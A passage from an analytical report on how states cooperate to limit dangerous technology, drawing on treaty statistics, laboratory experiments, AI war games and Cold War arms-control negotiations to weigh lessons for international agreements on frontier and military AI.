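1. If bipolarity helps forums, and does not merely keep the peace, then forums led by two rivals should outperform others that face a similar threat. A clear success among several independent powers would show that bipolarity isn't necessary for the level of success that forum reached.
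2. If Snidal is right, two-power talks should mostly fail over the division of gains, before there is anything to comply with. If the main problem is enforcement, they should fail because of cheating or the fear of it. Negotiating records can often tell these apart.
3. Group size should matter a good deal between two and about ten members, and much less after that, provided that members notice violations quickly. If large groups keep getting worse as they grow, poor monitoring or false alarms are a likelier cause than the temptation to free-ride.
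4. Blocs should help only when their leaders can deliver the other members. Where allies fear a separate deal, they should resist negotiations even if the proposed limits would make them safer.
5. As capability spreads from one or two leading states to many, agreements should become broader and shallower. If they become broader and stay demanding, Stone and colleagues' model is missing something important.
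6. Where states expect an agreement to last, they should take longer to negotiate it. This follows from Fearon's argument, and it means that slow talks are weak evidence of failure.

The first of these will be the hardest to test, because most cases with two dominant powers come from the Cold War, when several of the other conditions also held.

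## Statistics, experiments and war games on international cooperation

Governments have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, but researchers have measured the effects of very few of them. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic attempt to pool the results in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched about 24,000 records for quantitative evaluations of treaties among three or more countries and found 224. Only 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, reported enough detail to combine.

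Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but treaties in the other five fields, including security, had no measurable effect. Treaties in those five fields did better when they had enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference.

This counts somewhat against the idea that observable compliance makes agreements workable. Perhaps information about cheating is of little use unless the cheater faces consequences. States may also insist on monitoring where they most expect cheating, so monitored treaties would start with harder problems. The enforcement result could be biased in the opposite direction, because governments accept sanctions most readily when they already intend to comply.

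The number of countries seems to matter too. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, describe a "suggestive" pattern in which treaties from larger negotiating forums had less impact. They suspect that negotiators weaken the text to accommodate more countries. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that the better-performing treaties had about five members or fewer, but that these members may have been like-minded to begin with. The researchers planned the comparison in advance, and their protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists comparisons by enforcement and by number of parties.

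Saying that these treaties "do not work" still overstates the evidence. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of them may simply have had too little rigorous study. The pooled results are also Z-statistics, which divide each estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. This puts effects on child labour and trade flows on one scale, but a small effect in a huge sample can score higher than a large effect in a small one. An average over many treaties can also hide a few that matter a great deal.

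Studies that measured a treaty's effect at signature found more impact than those that measured it at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating may itself change how governments behave. But governments might sign because they have already decided to change course, in which case these studies would wrongly attribute the change to the treaty.

### States sign what they already intend to do

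This problem, known as selection, affects almost every statistical study of treaties. *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala 2010) argues that states often negotiate agreements that do little more than preserve the status quo, because they worry about cheating and do not know what implementation will cost. States could comply perfectly with such an agreement even if it changed nothing.

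Research on the International Monetary Fund shows how hard it is to tell whether a treaty changes governments' behaviour or attracts governments that already behave as it requires. Members can accept an obligation, under Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement, not to restrict payments for current transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted it restricted payments less than others did. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) modelled the decision to sign and concluded that most of the difference existed beforehand. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by comparing signatories with similar non-signatories, and still found an effect. They and von Stein disagreed even though they had better data than anyone has on secret weapons programmes.

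A treaty can also look worse than it is because of which countries join it. Hoffman and colleagues associate the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed for the diplomatic rewards, since they faced few consequences for breaking the treaty.

The most encouraging result for security comes from *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), in which Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that states that had ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The result held when they tried to account for the fact that states choose whether to join. No statistical adjustment can fully capture a government's private intentions, but this study tests a security treaty directly, unlike an average across 53 treaties.

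### Which organisations last

Treaties can fail while the organisations around them survive, so the survival of organisations has to be measured separately. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 formal organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them, or 39%, had ended by 2015. About half of those had lasted less than twenty years. Cooperation sometimes continued after an organisation ended, because in 101 cases another organisation absorbed or replaced it.

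*What kills international organisations?* reports that external shocks, such as wars, are a leading immediate cause of the death of international organisations. About a third of the 47 formal organisations that existed on the eve of the First World War ended during the war or within roughly a decade of the peace. The survivors had on average twice as many members as those that ended, and most of the longest-lasting ones did technical work, such as coordinating post or telegraphs.

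Larger organisations were also less likely to end over the two centuries as a whole. This is the opposite of what the treaty synthesis found about size, but the two studies measure different kinds of success. A broad body can remain useful to some members when others lose interest, and it can do so without ever asking much of them. (Successful organisations also attract members, so size may be partly a result of survival.)

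Security organisations had the highest risk of ending, though the difference was statistically clear only when Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted organisations with successors as survivors. When a technical body closes, another often takes over its work, whereas security bodies tend to close without a successor. An AI forum that agreed on testing standards might therefore outlast one that limited what states could build, partly because rivals would have less reason to fight over it.

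However, survival is an easy test to pass. In these data, an inactive organisation counts as dead only after ten years without a meeting or other visible activity, so one that meets regularly counts as alive even if it achieves nothing. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) finds that only about half of international economic organisations function properly.

Informal organisations appear to survive better than formal ones, but most are young, and many are not yet old enough for a fair comparison. Of the 149 that Vabulas and Snidal counted, only 19, or 13%, had ended without a replacement, while 36 had acquired a treaty, a secretariat or both. The number of informal organisations began to climb steeply in the 1980s, whereas the number of formal ones levelled off in the 1990s. The 94 that were still purely informal had an average age of 19 years, while formal organisations that ended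 did so at an average age of 23.

Vabulas and Snidal also found that informal organisations are smaller, averaging 24 members against 37 for formal ones. This would fit the theory that states need small groups to cooperate without a central bureaucracy. However, *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, which counts organisations founded with non-binding instruments, finds the two types similar in size. The result may depend on what counts as informal.

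None of these datasets can provide a strong test of bipolarity's effects. On the usual dating, there were several great powers from 1815 to the Second World War, two until about 1991, and then one for a while. A dataset may contain thousands of agreements, but all those signed in the same year share the same distribution of power, so there are in effect about three observations. For example, 5% of existing formal organisations ended in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s. Bipolarity may have been holding them together, but the Soviet collapse also removed the reason for organisations such as the Warsaw Pact, and the figures alone cannot separate these two explanations.

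### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid selection by deciding who plays in which group, though the players are mostly students with small sums at stake.

In *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) ran a version of the public-goods game with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each token a player put into the pool earned every member either 30% or 75% of what the player would have earned by keeping it, so a purely selfish player would contribute nothing at any group size.

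People contributed anyway, in large groups as well as small ones. At the 30% return, members of groups of 40 and 100 contributed more on average than members of groups of 4 and 10. At 75%, group size made little difference. One reason may be that a token in a larger pool benefits more people, which matters to players who care about the total benefit. Isaac, Walker and Williams rewarded many of their players with course credit instead of cash, which made groups of 100 affordable but may also have made players more willing to contribute.

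The smallest groups had four players, so the result leaves open whether two players have an advantage. *Cooperation in Small Groups* (2015), by Daniele Nosenzo, Simone Quercia and Martin Sefton, reports an experiment that included pairs. When the return was high, pairs cooperated most and groups of eight cooperated less than groups of four. When the return was low, groups of eight cooperated more than groups of four. So a small group seems to help most when cooperation is already attractive.

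In these games a generous player can partly make up for a selfish one, so they are a poor model of a technology with which one reckless developer could cause a disaster. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil studied a closer match, a Stag Hunt with many players, in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and everyone's payoff depended on the lowest choice in the group. All of them did best if everyone chose 7, but a player who expected even one low choice did better to choose low too.

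In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice soon fell to 1 and stayed there, while most pairs who played together repeatedly reached 7. Nobody in the large groups gained by exploiting the others, so greed cannot explain the collapse. Doubt about what one of fifteen strangers would do was enough to cause it. These results are better evidence than the ordinary public-goods experiments for keeping the number of necessary parties small in an AI agreement that a single defector could ruin. Unlike diplomats, however, the players could not talk to each other.

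### A shared danger with an unknown limit

Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested how likely a shared catastrophe must seem before people act to prevent it, a question that also applies to states, in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). Students in groups of six received €40 each, and each group had ten rounds to put a total of €120 into a common fund. A fair share was €20 per student. If the group fell short, its members risked losing whatever they had kept.

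| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | What a player keeps if all pay a fair share | Average outcome if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 90%, half the groups still failed, even though each player was five times better off if everyone paid than if nobody did. The threat of loss greatly increased cooperation, but only when the loss was very likely. Few governments put the chance of an AI catastrophe near 90%, though states have more to lose than €40 and may act on smaller risks.

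Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, tested how people behave when they know a dangerous threshold exists but not where it is. Groups of ten could discuss targets and make non-binding pledges before contributing. Each player had ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each, and every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15.

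When players knew the threshold, most groups reached it, even when the size of the loss was uncertain. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Players gave less than they had pledged, and disaster became very likely.

The incentives explain why. If a group knows the threshold and is one €1 chip short of it, a player who withholds that chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only about 1 in 100. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the player who gives the chip, who also gets back the 5 cents that every chip returns. Giving up €1 for 20 cents makes no sense for that player, even though the chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. Uncertainty about the threshold thus turns a coordination problem back into a Prisoner's Dilemma, although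 the danger is as real as before and everybody knows about it.

By the same arithmetic, a €1 chip becomes worth giving once the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested narrower ranges in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) and found that behaviour changed sharply at a dividing line. Modest progress in locating a danger might therefore not improve cooperation until the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

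Frontier AI looks like the bad case because nobody can say at what level of capability developers would lose control of a system, if such a threshold exists at all. Each government can therefore tell itself that one more step is probably safe, and it will usually be right. This uncertainty may matter more than disputes about how severe the catastrophe would be. A treaty can set a limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a system, but going slightly over it would not automatically cause a disaster, so the parties would have to penalize violations themselves.

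Penalties increase cooperation in the laboratory. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let members of four-person groups pay to reduce each other's earnings. In groups that stayed together, contributions rose close to the maximum with this option and fell over time without it. But the students could fine each other at modest cost, and experiments with small cash payments cannot measure how different it is to punish a nuclear-armed state.

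### War games about AI

War games include some of the politics that statistics and experiments leave out. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies that compete to develop increasingly powerful systems, while facilitators decide what follows from their choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years.

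In the war games, races between teams were destabilising, and international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Poor cybersecurity could upset the balance between competitors, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. Governments also had trouble aligning companies' interests with their own.

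The evidence consists of what the facilitators noticed, and they did not compare games that differed in only one condition. They had also designed the exercise and had a say in which agreements proved effective. People who sign up for a game about AI risk may be unusually ready to take that risk seriously. The 43 games are useful for finding problems that a treaty designer would otherwise overlook, but not for estimating how likely Washington and Beijing are to cooperate.

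Newer exercises have much the same limitation. *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. These were a sensible way to work out how events might plausibly unfold, but they do not measure how often rivals reach agreement. A stronger design would run many games from the same starting position, assign players at random, and vary only the number of powers or the quality of monitoring.

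### Where the results fit the theory

The theory of group size fits the experimental results best when every player is indispensable. In Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's game, pairs sustained high effort but large groups did not, which fits the argument that each additional party is another possible source of failure. The theory fits less well when contributions add up. The public-goods model can also produce cooperation in large groups, but through the threat of future defection, and players in Isaac, Walker and Williams' experiment seem to have had other motives as well.

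Hoffman and colleagues' results fit the expected trade-off between broad membership and deep commitment, though selection could produce the same pattern. Their finding on transparency is harder to reconcile with the theory. If states reciprocate as Oye describes, better information should help even when a treaty has no formal sanctions, because the other parties can retaliate on their own. Either they often do not retaliate, or the transparency rules in these treaties reveal too little for them to act on. If the second explanation is right, verification that detects violations could still help.

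Threshold games support the claim that a shared fear can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a game in which cooperation is easier, but they also show that the players need to know roughly where the danger begins, which the theory of payoffs tends to leave unstated. Without that knowledge, two governments could both fear losing control of AI and still race towards it.

These experiments barely test Snidal's argument about relative gains. Experimenters pay participants according to their own earnings, not whether they finish ahead of others, so participants have little reason to worry about relative gains. The experiments also lack defined alliances. Good cooperation between two students is therefore weak evidence that two superpowers would cooperate, and the advantage of pairs in these experiments does not show that bipolarity has an advantage.

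## Cold War forums between two blocs

For most of the Cold War, two dominant powers each led an alliance, yet some forums produced agreements while others produced none. Because the successes and failures shared this two-bloc structure, it cannot explain on its own why some talks succeeded. The most useful comparison comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when largely the same states negotiated about European security in two forums at once, with very different results. This section begins with an earlier forum, which failed when only one state had the atomic bomb.

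### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states to find ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. Only the United States had the bomb at the time. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reconstructs what went wrong, mostly from American sources.

An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own the raw materials for bombs and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread them among several countries, so that no state would be far behind if the arrangement collapsed. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. He wanted no vetoes in atomic matters and swift punishment for violators. A survey of Soviet resources would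 come first, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

Five days later, Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

Whichever side moved first would be exposed. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The sequence Gromyko proposed would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Because only one side had atomic weapons, it was hard to find a sequence of steps equally safe for both. Zaidi and Dafoe list nuclear and conventional parity among the few circumstances,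 rather far from the actual ones, in which a deal might have been possible.

The Commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the plan's adoption. The majority was of little use without the agreement of the Soviet Union, the state the other ten wanted to restrain.

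Baruch had made the veto his main issue, but critics at the time thought it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would be war, and states could go to war whatever the voting rules were.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Soviet cables described by the Wilson Center show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, added a call for international inspection in November 1946, after Americans attacked their proposals for lacking one. They probably did this to look reasonable rather than because they wanted a deal. By mid-1946 American officials were also negotiating mainly for propaganda. Many of them expected to stay ahead for years, so they did not fear an arms race enough to make concessions. The first Soviet test came in August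 1949. Baruch had told the Commission, in *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb".

This looks like what Oye calls Deadlock, in which the parties have no common interest that a better forum could bring out. The case is an imperfect test of blocs, because NATO was not founded until 1949 and the Warsaw Pact not until 1955. It is better evidence about concentrated capability, because when one of two rivals holds all of a capability, the other has a strong reason to catch up before it signs an agreement.

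### Two superpowers and fifteen other states

The Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament began meeting in Geneva in 1962, when both superpowers had large arsenals and firm alliances. The United States and the Soviet Union were its permanent co-chairs, and it had five members from each alliance and eight from neither. France never took its seat, so the committee's report for 1966 listed only seventeen participants (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, 1966).

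The Committee's best-known product is the NPT, but the treaty's central bargain was drafted outside the Committee's meetings. The superpowers had submitted separate drafts in 1965 and disagreed chiefly about NATO. Moscow wanted a text that would keep West Germany from sharing control of nuclear weapons, and Washington wanted to protect its arrangements with its allies. A small US–Soviet working group took up the wording in New York in September 1966. NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT* (2000), a collection of documents, includes an American memorandum on Soviet changes meant to meet US objections and the record of a private NATO Council meeting from the same week.

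Washington thus had to negotiate with its allies as well as its rival. A State Department history of the talks has one chapter on consultations with allies before the Committee's early 1967 session and another on those after it. On 24 August 1967 the superpowers finally submitted what the United Nations yearbook calls "identical but separate" drafts, with the article on inspections still blank.

The other members then influenced the text. The August draft mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. After pressure from Mexico and others, the January 1968 text included an article obliging the parties to negotiate on disarmament. The superpowers probably would not have written such an obligation for themselves if they had negotiated alone. When Alva Myrdal of Sweden addressed the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament about the January text, she joined earlier speakers in expressing relief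 that the co-chairs had agreed, but her delegation still submitted amendments.

The two leaders could not win every country's support for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) documents resistance in India and Brazil, both members of the Committee, and in Australia, an American ally whose prime minister wanted to keep a nuclear option. Australia ratified the treaty in 1973, Brazil did not join until 1998, and India has never joined.

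Other agreements of the period needed even fewer negotiators. American and Soviet delegates signed the hotline agreement in Geneva in June 1963, while the Committee was in session there, but the agreement bound only their two governments. Ioana Puscas, of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, notes that Washington and Moscow used the line during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

A partial test ban followed within weeks. The Committee had spent more than a year on a ban on all nuclear tests, but it was stuck on how many inspections a year would be enough to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. The United States asked for seven, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and left underground tests out of the ban. They finished in under two weeks because each side could detect tests in the air,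 in space or under water from outside the other's territory. More than a hundred states later joined, though France and China refused.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 stayed bilateral. Moscow later signed similar agreements with Britain, West Germany and France, one at a time.

All this supports the limited claim that two governments could settle the hard part of a text quickly, and larger forums could then improve it and give it wider support. But none of the quick agreements required either superpower to give up weapons it already had, so there was little to divide and not much to lose if the other side cheated. The hotline and the test ban also came within ten months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the fear of war was unusually fresh.

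### Two sets of talks about one continent

On 30 October 1973, twelve NATO states and seven Warsaw Pact states began talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR), which were meant to cut the armies facing each other in Central Europe. All nineteen also took part in the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), which had opened in Helsinki that July with 35 members. The other sixteen were mostly neutral countries, very small ones, and NATO members such as France that stayed out of the Vienna talks.

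| | Troop talks in Vienna | CSCE, including Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| States | 19, all in one of two blocs | 35, including neutrals |
| Main military aim | Cut forces to equal levels | Give notice of large exercises and let others watch |
| Needed agreed troop totals? | Yes, in NATO's view | No |
| Area | Seven countries in Central Europe | Most of Europe; from 1986, all of it as far as the Urals |
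| Result | None by 1989 | Voluntary rules in 1975, binding ones with inspections in 1986 |

Vienna had the same two superpowers, about half as many states, and no neutrals to complicate matters, but it did not do better. This suggests that having fewer parties and a clean division into two blocs was not what mattered most.

One reason the talks failed is that neither side had joined them mainly to reduce its troops. The CIA's *Current Issues in the Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction (MBFR) Negotiations* (1974) gives the Western aims as making war less likely and the two sides' forces less unequal. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) describes more tactical motives. Moscow wanted the CSCE, and the West would attend only if Moscow agreed to troop talks. The Nixon administration wanted an argument against Senator Mike Mansfield, who was pressing to bring American soldiers home from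 Germany. With talks under way, it could argue that the soldiers were bargaining chips and should not be withdrawn for nothing.

Linking the two conferences got both of them started but could not keep the troop talks moving. Once the CSCE had met, Moscow had what it wanted from the link, and as the pressure for withdrawals subsided, Washington no longer had a reason to hurry. Within the CSCE, by contrast, the trade was part of the agreement itself. The Soviet Union got recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and Western states got commitments on human rights and contact between people. A party that walked out would have lost what it had gained from the agreement.

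### The missing 150,000 soldiers

NATO wanted each side to reduce its ground troops to a common ceiling of about 700,000. The Warsaw Pact first proposed that both sides cut by the same percentage, about 17%. Which plan was fair depended on how many troops the Pact already had, and the two sides' counts of those troops differed by more than 150,000. The last row of this table applies the Pact's 17% cut to each count, using NATO's figure for its own troops.

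| Ground troops, 1976 | NATO's count of the Pact | The Pact's own count |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact | about 960,000 | 805,000 |
| NATO | about 791,000 | about 791,000 |
| Pact cut needed to reach 700,000 | about 260,000 | 105,000 |
| Pact lead if both sides cut 17% | about 140,000 | about 12,000 |

Equal percentage cuts would have left the armies almost level by the Pact's figures, but would have preserved most of a large Eastern advantage by NATO's. The dispute over data was therefore also a dispute over which side should give up more.

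Brady suggests that part of the gap may have come from different counting rules. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, while the Pact counted people who did jobs that normally belong to ground forces. The gap was about the same size when the two sides exchanged updated figures in 1980. Western negotiators then asked for figures on individual divisions, and their Eastern counterparts suspected them of using the talks to learn how the Pact's armies were organised. Baruch's survey of Soviet resources had raised the same difficulty, because information that would reassure one side might also help it win a war.

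The other major obstacle was West Germany, whose army made up nearly half of NATO's troops in the area. NATO wanted one collective ceiling, so that if the Dutch cut their forces, another member could make up the difference. The Pact wanted a ceiling for each country, because it feared that the other member would be West Germany. Christoph Bluth finds from Eastern archives that the Pact was trying to constrain West Germany's military while preserving its own advantages. The numbers problem therefore remained despite the alliances, because negotiators now had to settle how far one bloc could control the distribution of forces inside the other.

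Both sides made concessions. In 1973 NATO first proposed to withdraw 29,000 American soldiers if the Soviets withdrew 68,000 soldiers and 1,700 tanks. The Pact accepted the common ceiling in principle in 1978, on condition that NATO accept the Pact's data. In 1979 NATO asked for the withdrawal of 30,000 Soviets in return for 13,000 Americans, and in July 1980 the Pact offered 20,000 for the same 13,000, which left the two sides only 10,000 soldiers apart on the first cuts. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, had suggested that no country should supply more than half of its alliance's forces in the region, and the Pact proposed something similar. But NATO would not sign without agreed data, and no agreement followed.

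Snidal's argument about relative gains fits this record well, since the talks broke down over how to divide the reductions. The Deadlock explanation also fits, since Brady found that neither side entered with a clear strategy for reaching agreement, and governments that badly wanted an agreement might have found a way to accept an uncertain count.

### Why Helsinki and Stockholm produced rules

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states undertook to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance, and could invite observers if they wished. The Soviet Union had to announce only exercises within 250 kilometres of its western frontier. These rules did not depend on how many soldiers a state had, so a government could understate its forces by 150,000 soldiers and still comply. Other states could also check compliance one exercise at a time, because an exercise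 of 25,000 soldiers is hard to conceal.

These promises were modest and voluntary. Brady thought in 1981 that a broader conference might never agree on anything mandatory or militarily significant, and considered it risky to move hopes from Vienna to a forum that did not yet exist. But a CSCE follow-up meeting in Madrid approved such a conference in 1983, and in September 1986, after more than two and a half years of negotiation in Stockholm, all 35 states adopted binding rules. They had to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers if 17,000 troops took part. A state that suspected a violation could demand an inspection. The host could not refuse and had to admit inspectors within 36 hours of the request, but it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year.

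Neutral states helped the CSCE in ways that had no equivalent in Vienna. The CSCE worked by consensus, so a proposal from either alliance needed the other's consent, and each found it easier to accept a compromise from Austria, Finland, Sweden or Switzerland than one from the opposing bloc. The neutrals supplied the draft that the Madrid meeting finally agreed on, and they coordinated much of the drafting in Stockholm. They also wanted warning of any surprise attack for their own sake, because they lay between the two alliances' armies.

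However, mediation could not produce the central concession, which was Soviet acceptance of inspections. Soviet negotiators had treated inspections as espionage for years, but in August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, came to Stockholm and accepted them. The neutral states had taken part throughout, so their role cannot explain the timing. The obvious difference was that Mikhail Gorbachev had become Soviet leader in March 1985.

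The change soon extended to the data. In July 1988 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that they had to publish truthful figures, because the enemy already knew the real ones to within tens of thousands of men. RRCHNM's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988) records his argument that false figures would let the world accuse the Pact of lying. If Yazov was right about Western intelligence, secrecy had for some time protected much less than Soviet negotiators had claimed.

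The Warsaw Pact published its military figures in January 1989 and claimed rough parity with NATO. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* reported that NATO's commander, General John Galvin, rejected that claim but said the data would help the two sides understand each other. The Vienna troop talks closed a few days later without an agreement, despite a more cooperative Soviet leadership. Governments then began new talks in Vienna with a different design.

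### Counting tanks instead of soldiers

The new talks opened in March 1989 and led to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed on 19 November 1990. Its negotiators counted weapons rather than troops. A Western official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* said that equipment was easier to verify and was what captured and held ground. The treaty set the same ceilings for both blocs between the Atlantic and the Urals, and limited the share of a bloc's total that one country could hold.

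| Equipment | Ceiling for each bloc | Most that one country could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The cuts were very unequal. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, NATO estimated that the Pact had 51,500 tanks and NATO had 16,424. The Pact's figures were 59,470 for itself and 30,690 for NATO. The Pact would have to give up well over half its tanks on either count, while NATO would have to give up about a third by the Pact's count and none by its own. The two sides never had to agree on these starting numbers, because the treaty limited what remained. The treaty's structure also drew on the failed talks, where NATO had defended collective ceilings for years. Its limit on one country's share was a looser version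 of Schmidt's idea.

Disputes over data also nearly defeated this treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), US officials told President Bush that the Soviet Union's figures at signature were 20,000 to 40,000 items lower than its earlier data implied. Soviet diplomats explained that their army had moved equipment east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area, during the negotiations. A second dispute concerned weapons that Moscow had reassigned to coastal defence, naval infantry and other units it considered exempt. FAS's *Over my dead body!* reports that Secretary of State James Baker announced on 14 February 1991 that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate while Moscow insisted on these exemptions.

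The negotiators resolved the first dispute that month, after documents supported the Soviet account. They resolved the second by June, when Moscow agreed to offset the reassigned weapons with other cuts. An argument over data had blocked the earlier talks for most of fifteen years. This time the parties had agreed on how to define each weapon, a standing group in Vienna handled disagreements, and both sides wanted to save the treaty.

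The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991 and the Soviet Union in December, before the treaty took effect. The successor states divided the Soviet quota among themselves, and by the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. Former Warsaw Pact members complied on this scale after their bloc had ceased to exist, which shows that defined alliances were not necessary for carrying out the agreement. The alliances had helped governments write it, because governments could negotiate a single ceiling for each side instead of bargaining over 22 separate ceilings from scratch.

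The two blocs may also have affected how long the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe lasted. In 1999 Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO while the treaty still counted their tanks in the Eastern group. An amended version signed that year replaced the bloc ceilings with national ones, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended theirs. The end of the blocs had made the original design obsolete, and the amended version would have fixed this, but the dispute over Russian troops kept it from taking effect.

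### Structure or political change

The obvious alternative to a structural explanation is that Gorbachev was responsible for the cooperation. The number of great powers and the membership of the two alliances hardly changed between 1973 and 1988, but negotiating results changed within eighteen months of his taking office. The deepest military cuts came when the Eastern bloc was already falling apart, which should have made agreement harder if bipolarity had been driving cooperation.

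Political change is also only a partial explanation. The hotline, the test ban, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the Helsinki rules all came before Gorbachev, so modest measures did not require a sympathetic leader, although inspections and deep cuts may have. Bluth reports that Soviet military leaders saw the conventional balance shifting towards the West in the 1980s, which would have given Moscow good reason to accept equal ceilings. In August 1990, during the CFE talks, West Germany promised that a united Germany would keep no more than 370,000 troops, which gave Moscow part of what it had wanted since 1973.

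The design of an agreement seems to have determined how much political goodwill it needed. Governments that distrusted each other could accept an agreement if a violation would be visible and not very dangerous. An agreement that depended on secret numbers and required unequal sacrifices had to wait until a Soviet leader was willing to disclose those numbers and give up more than the other bloc.

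Having two powers and firm blocs was not enough to produce agreement. It mostly made agreement faster and gave it a convenient form. Nearly all of these cases had two powers, firm blocs and the fear of nuclear war, so we can't tell from them which of the three was necessary.

### Applying the Vienna Document to military AI

The Stockholm rules grew into the Vienna Document, which the CSCE states first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011. It added annual exchanges of military information and further inspections. The CSCE became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Miotto (2025), who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, proposes in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states inside and outside the OSCE borrow from the Vienna Document to make military AI more predictable.

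One proposal is to leave AI software alone. States are unlikely to reveal the weaknesses of their AI systems, and experts aren't sure how to test such systems reliably even with full access. But if a neighbour sends a drone with autonomous navigation to patrol the border, a government may care more about why the drone is there than about how its code works. A similar choice, to count what outsiders could see, made the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) possible.

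Miotto's measures would be voluntary. States would include AI in the information they exchange about military budgets, research and doctrine, and discuss it at the OSCE's existing seminars for senior officers. When they deploy a new type of AI-equipped vehicle or aircraft, they would demonstrate it to the others, as they already must for new types of major weapons. If an autonomous drone strayed across a border, designated contacts would quickly explain the incident, and governments would keep a shared record of such incidents. He leaves out the document's rules on observing military activities, which he expects states to find too intrusive.

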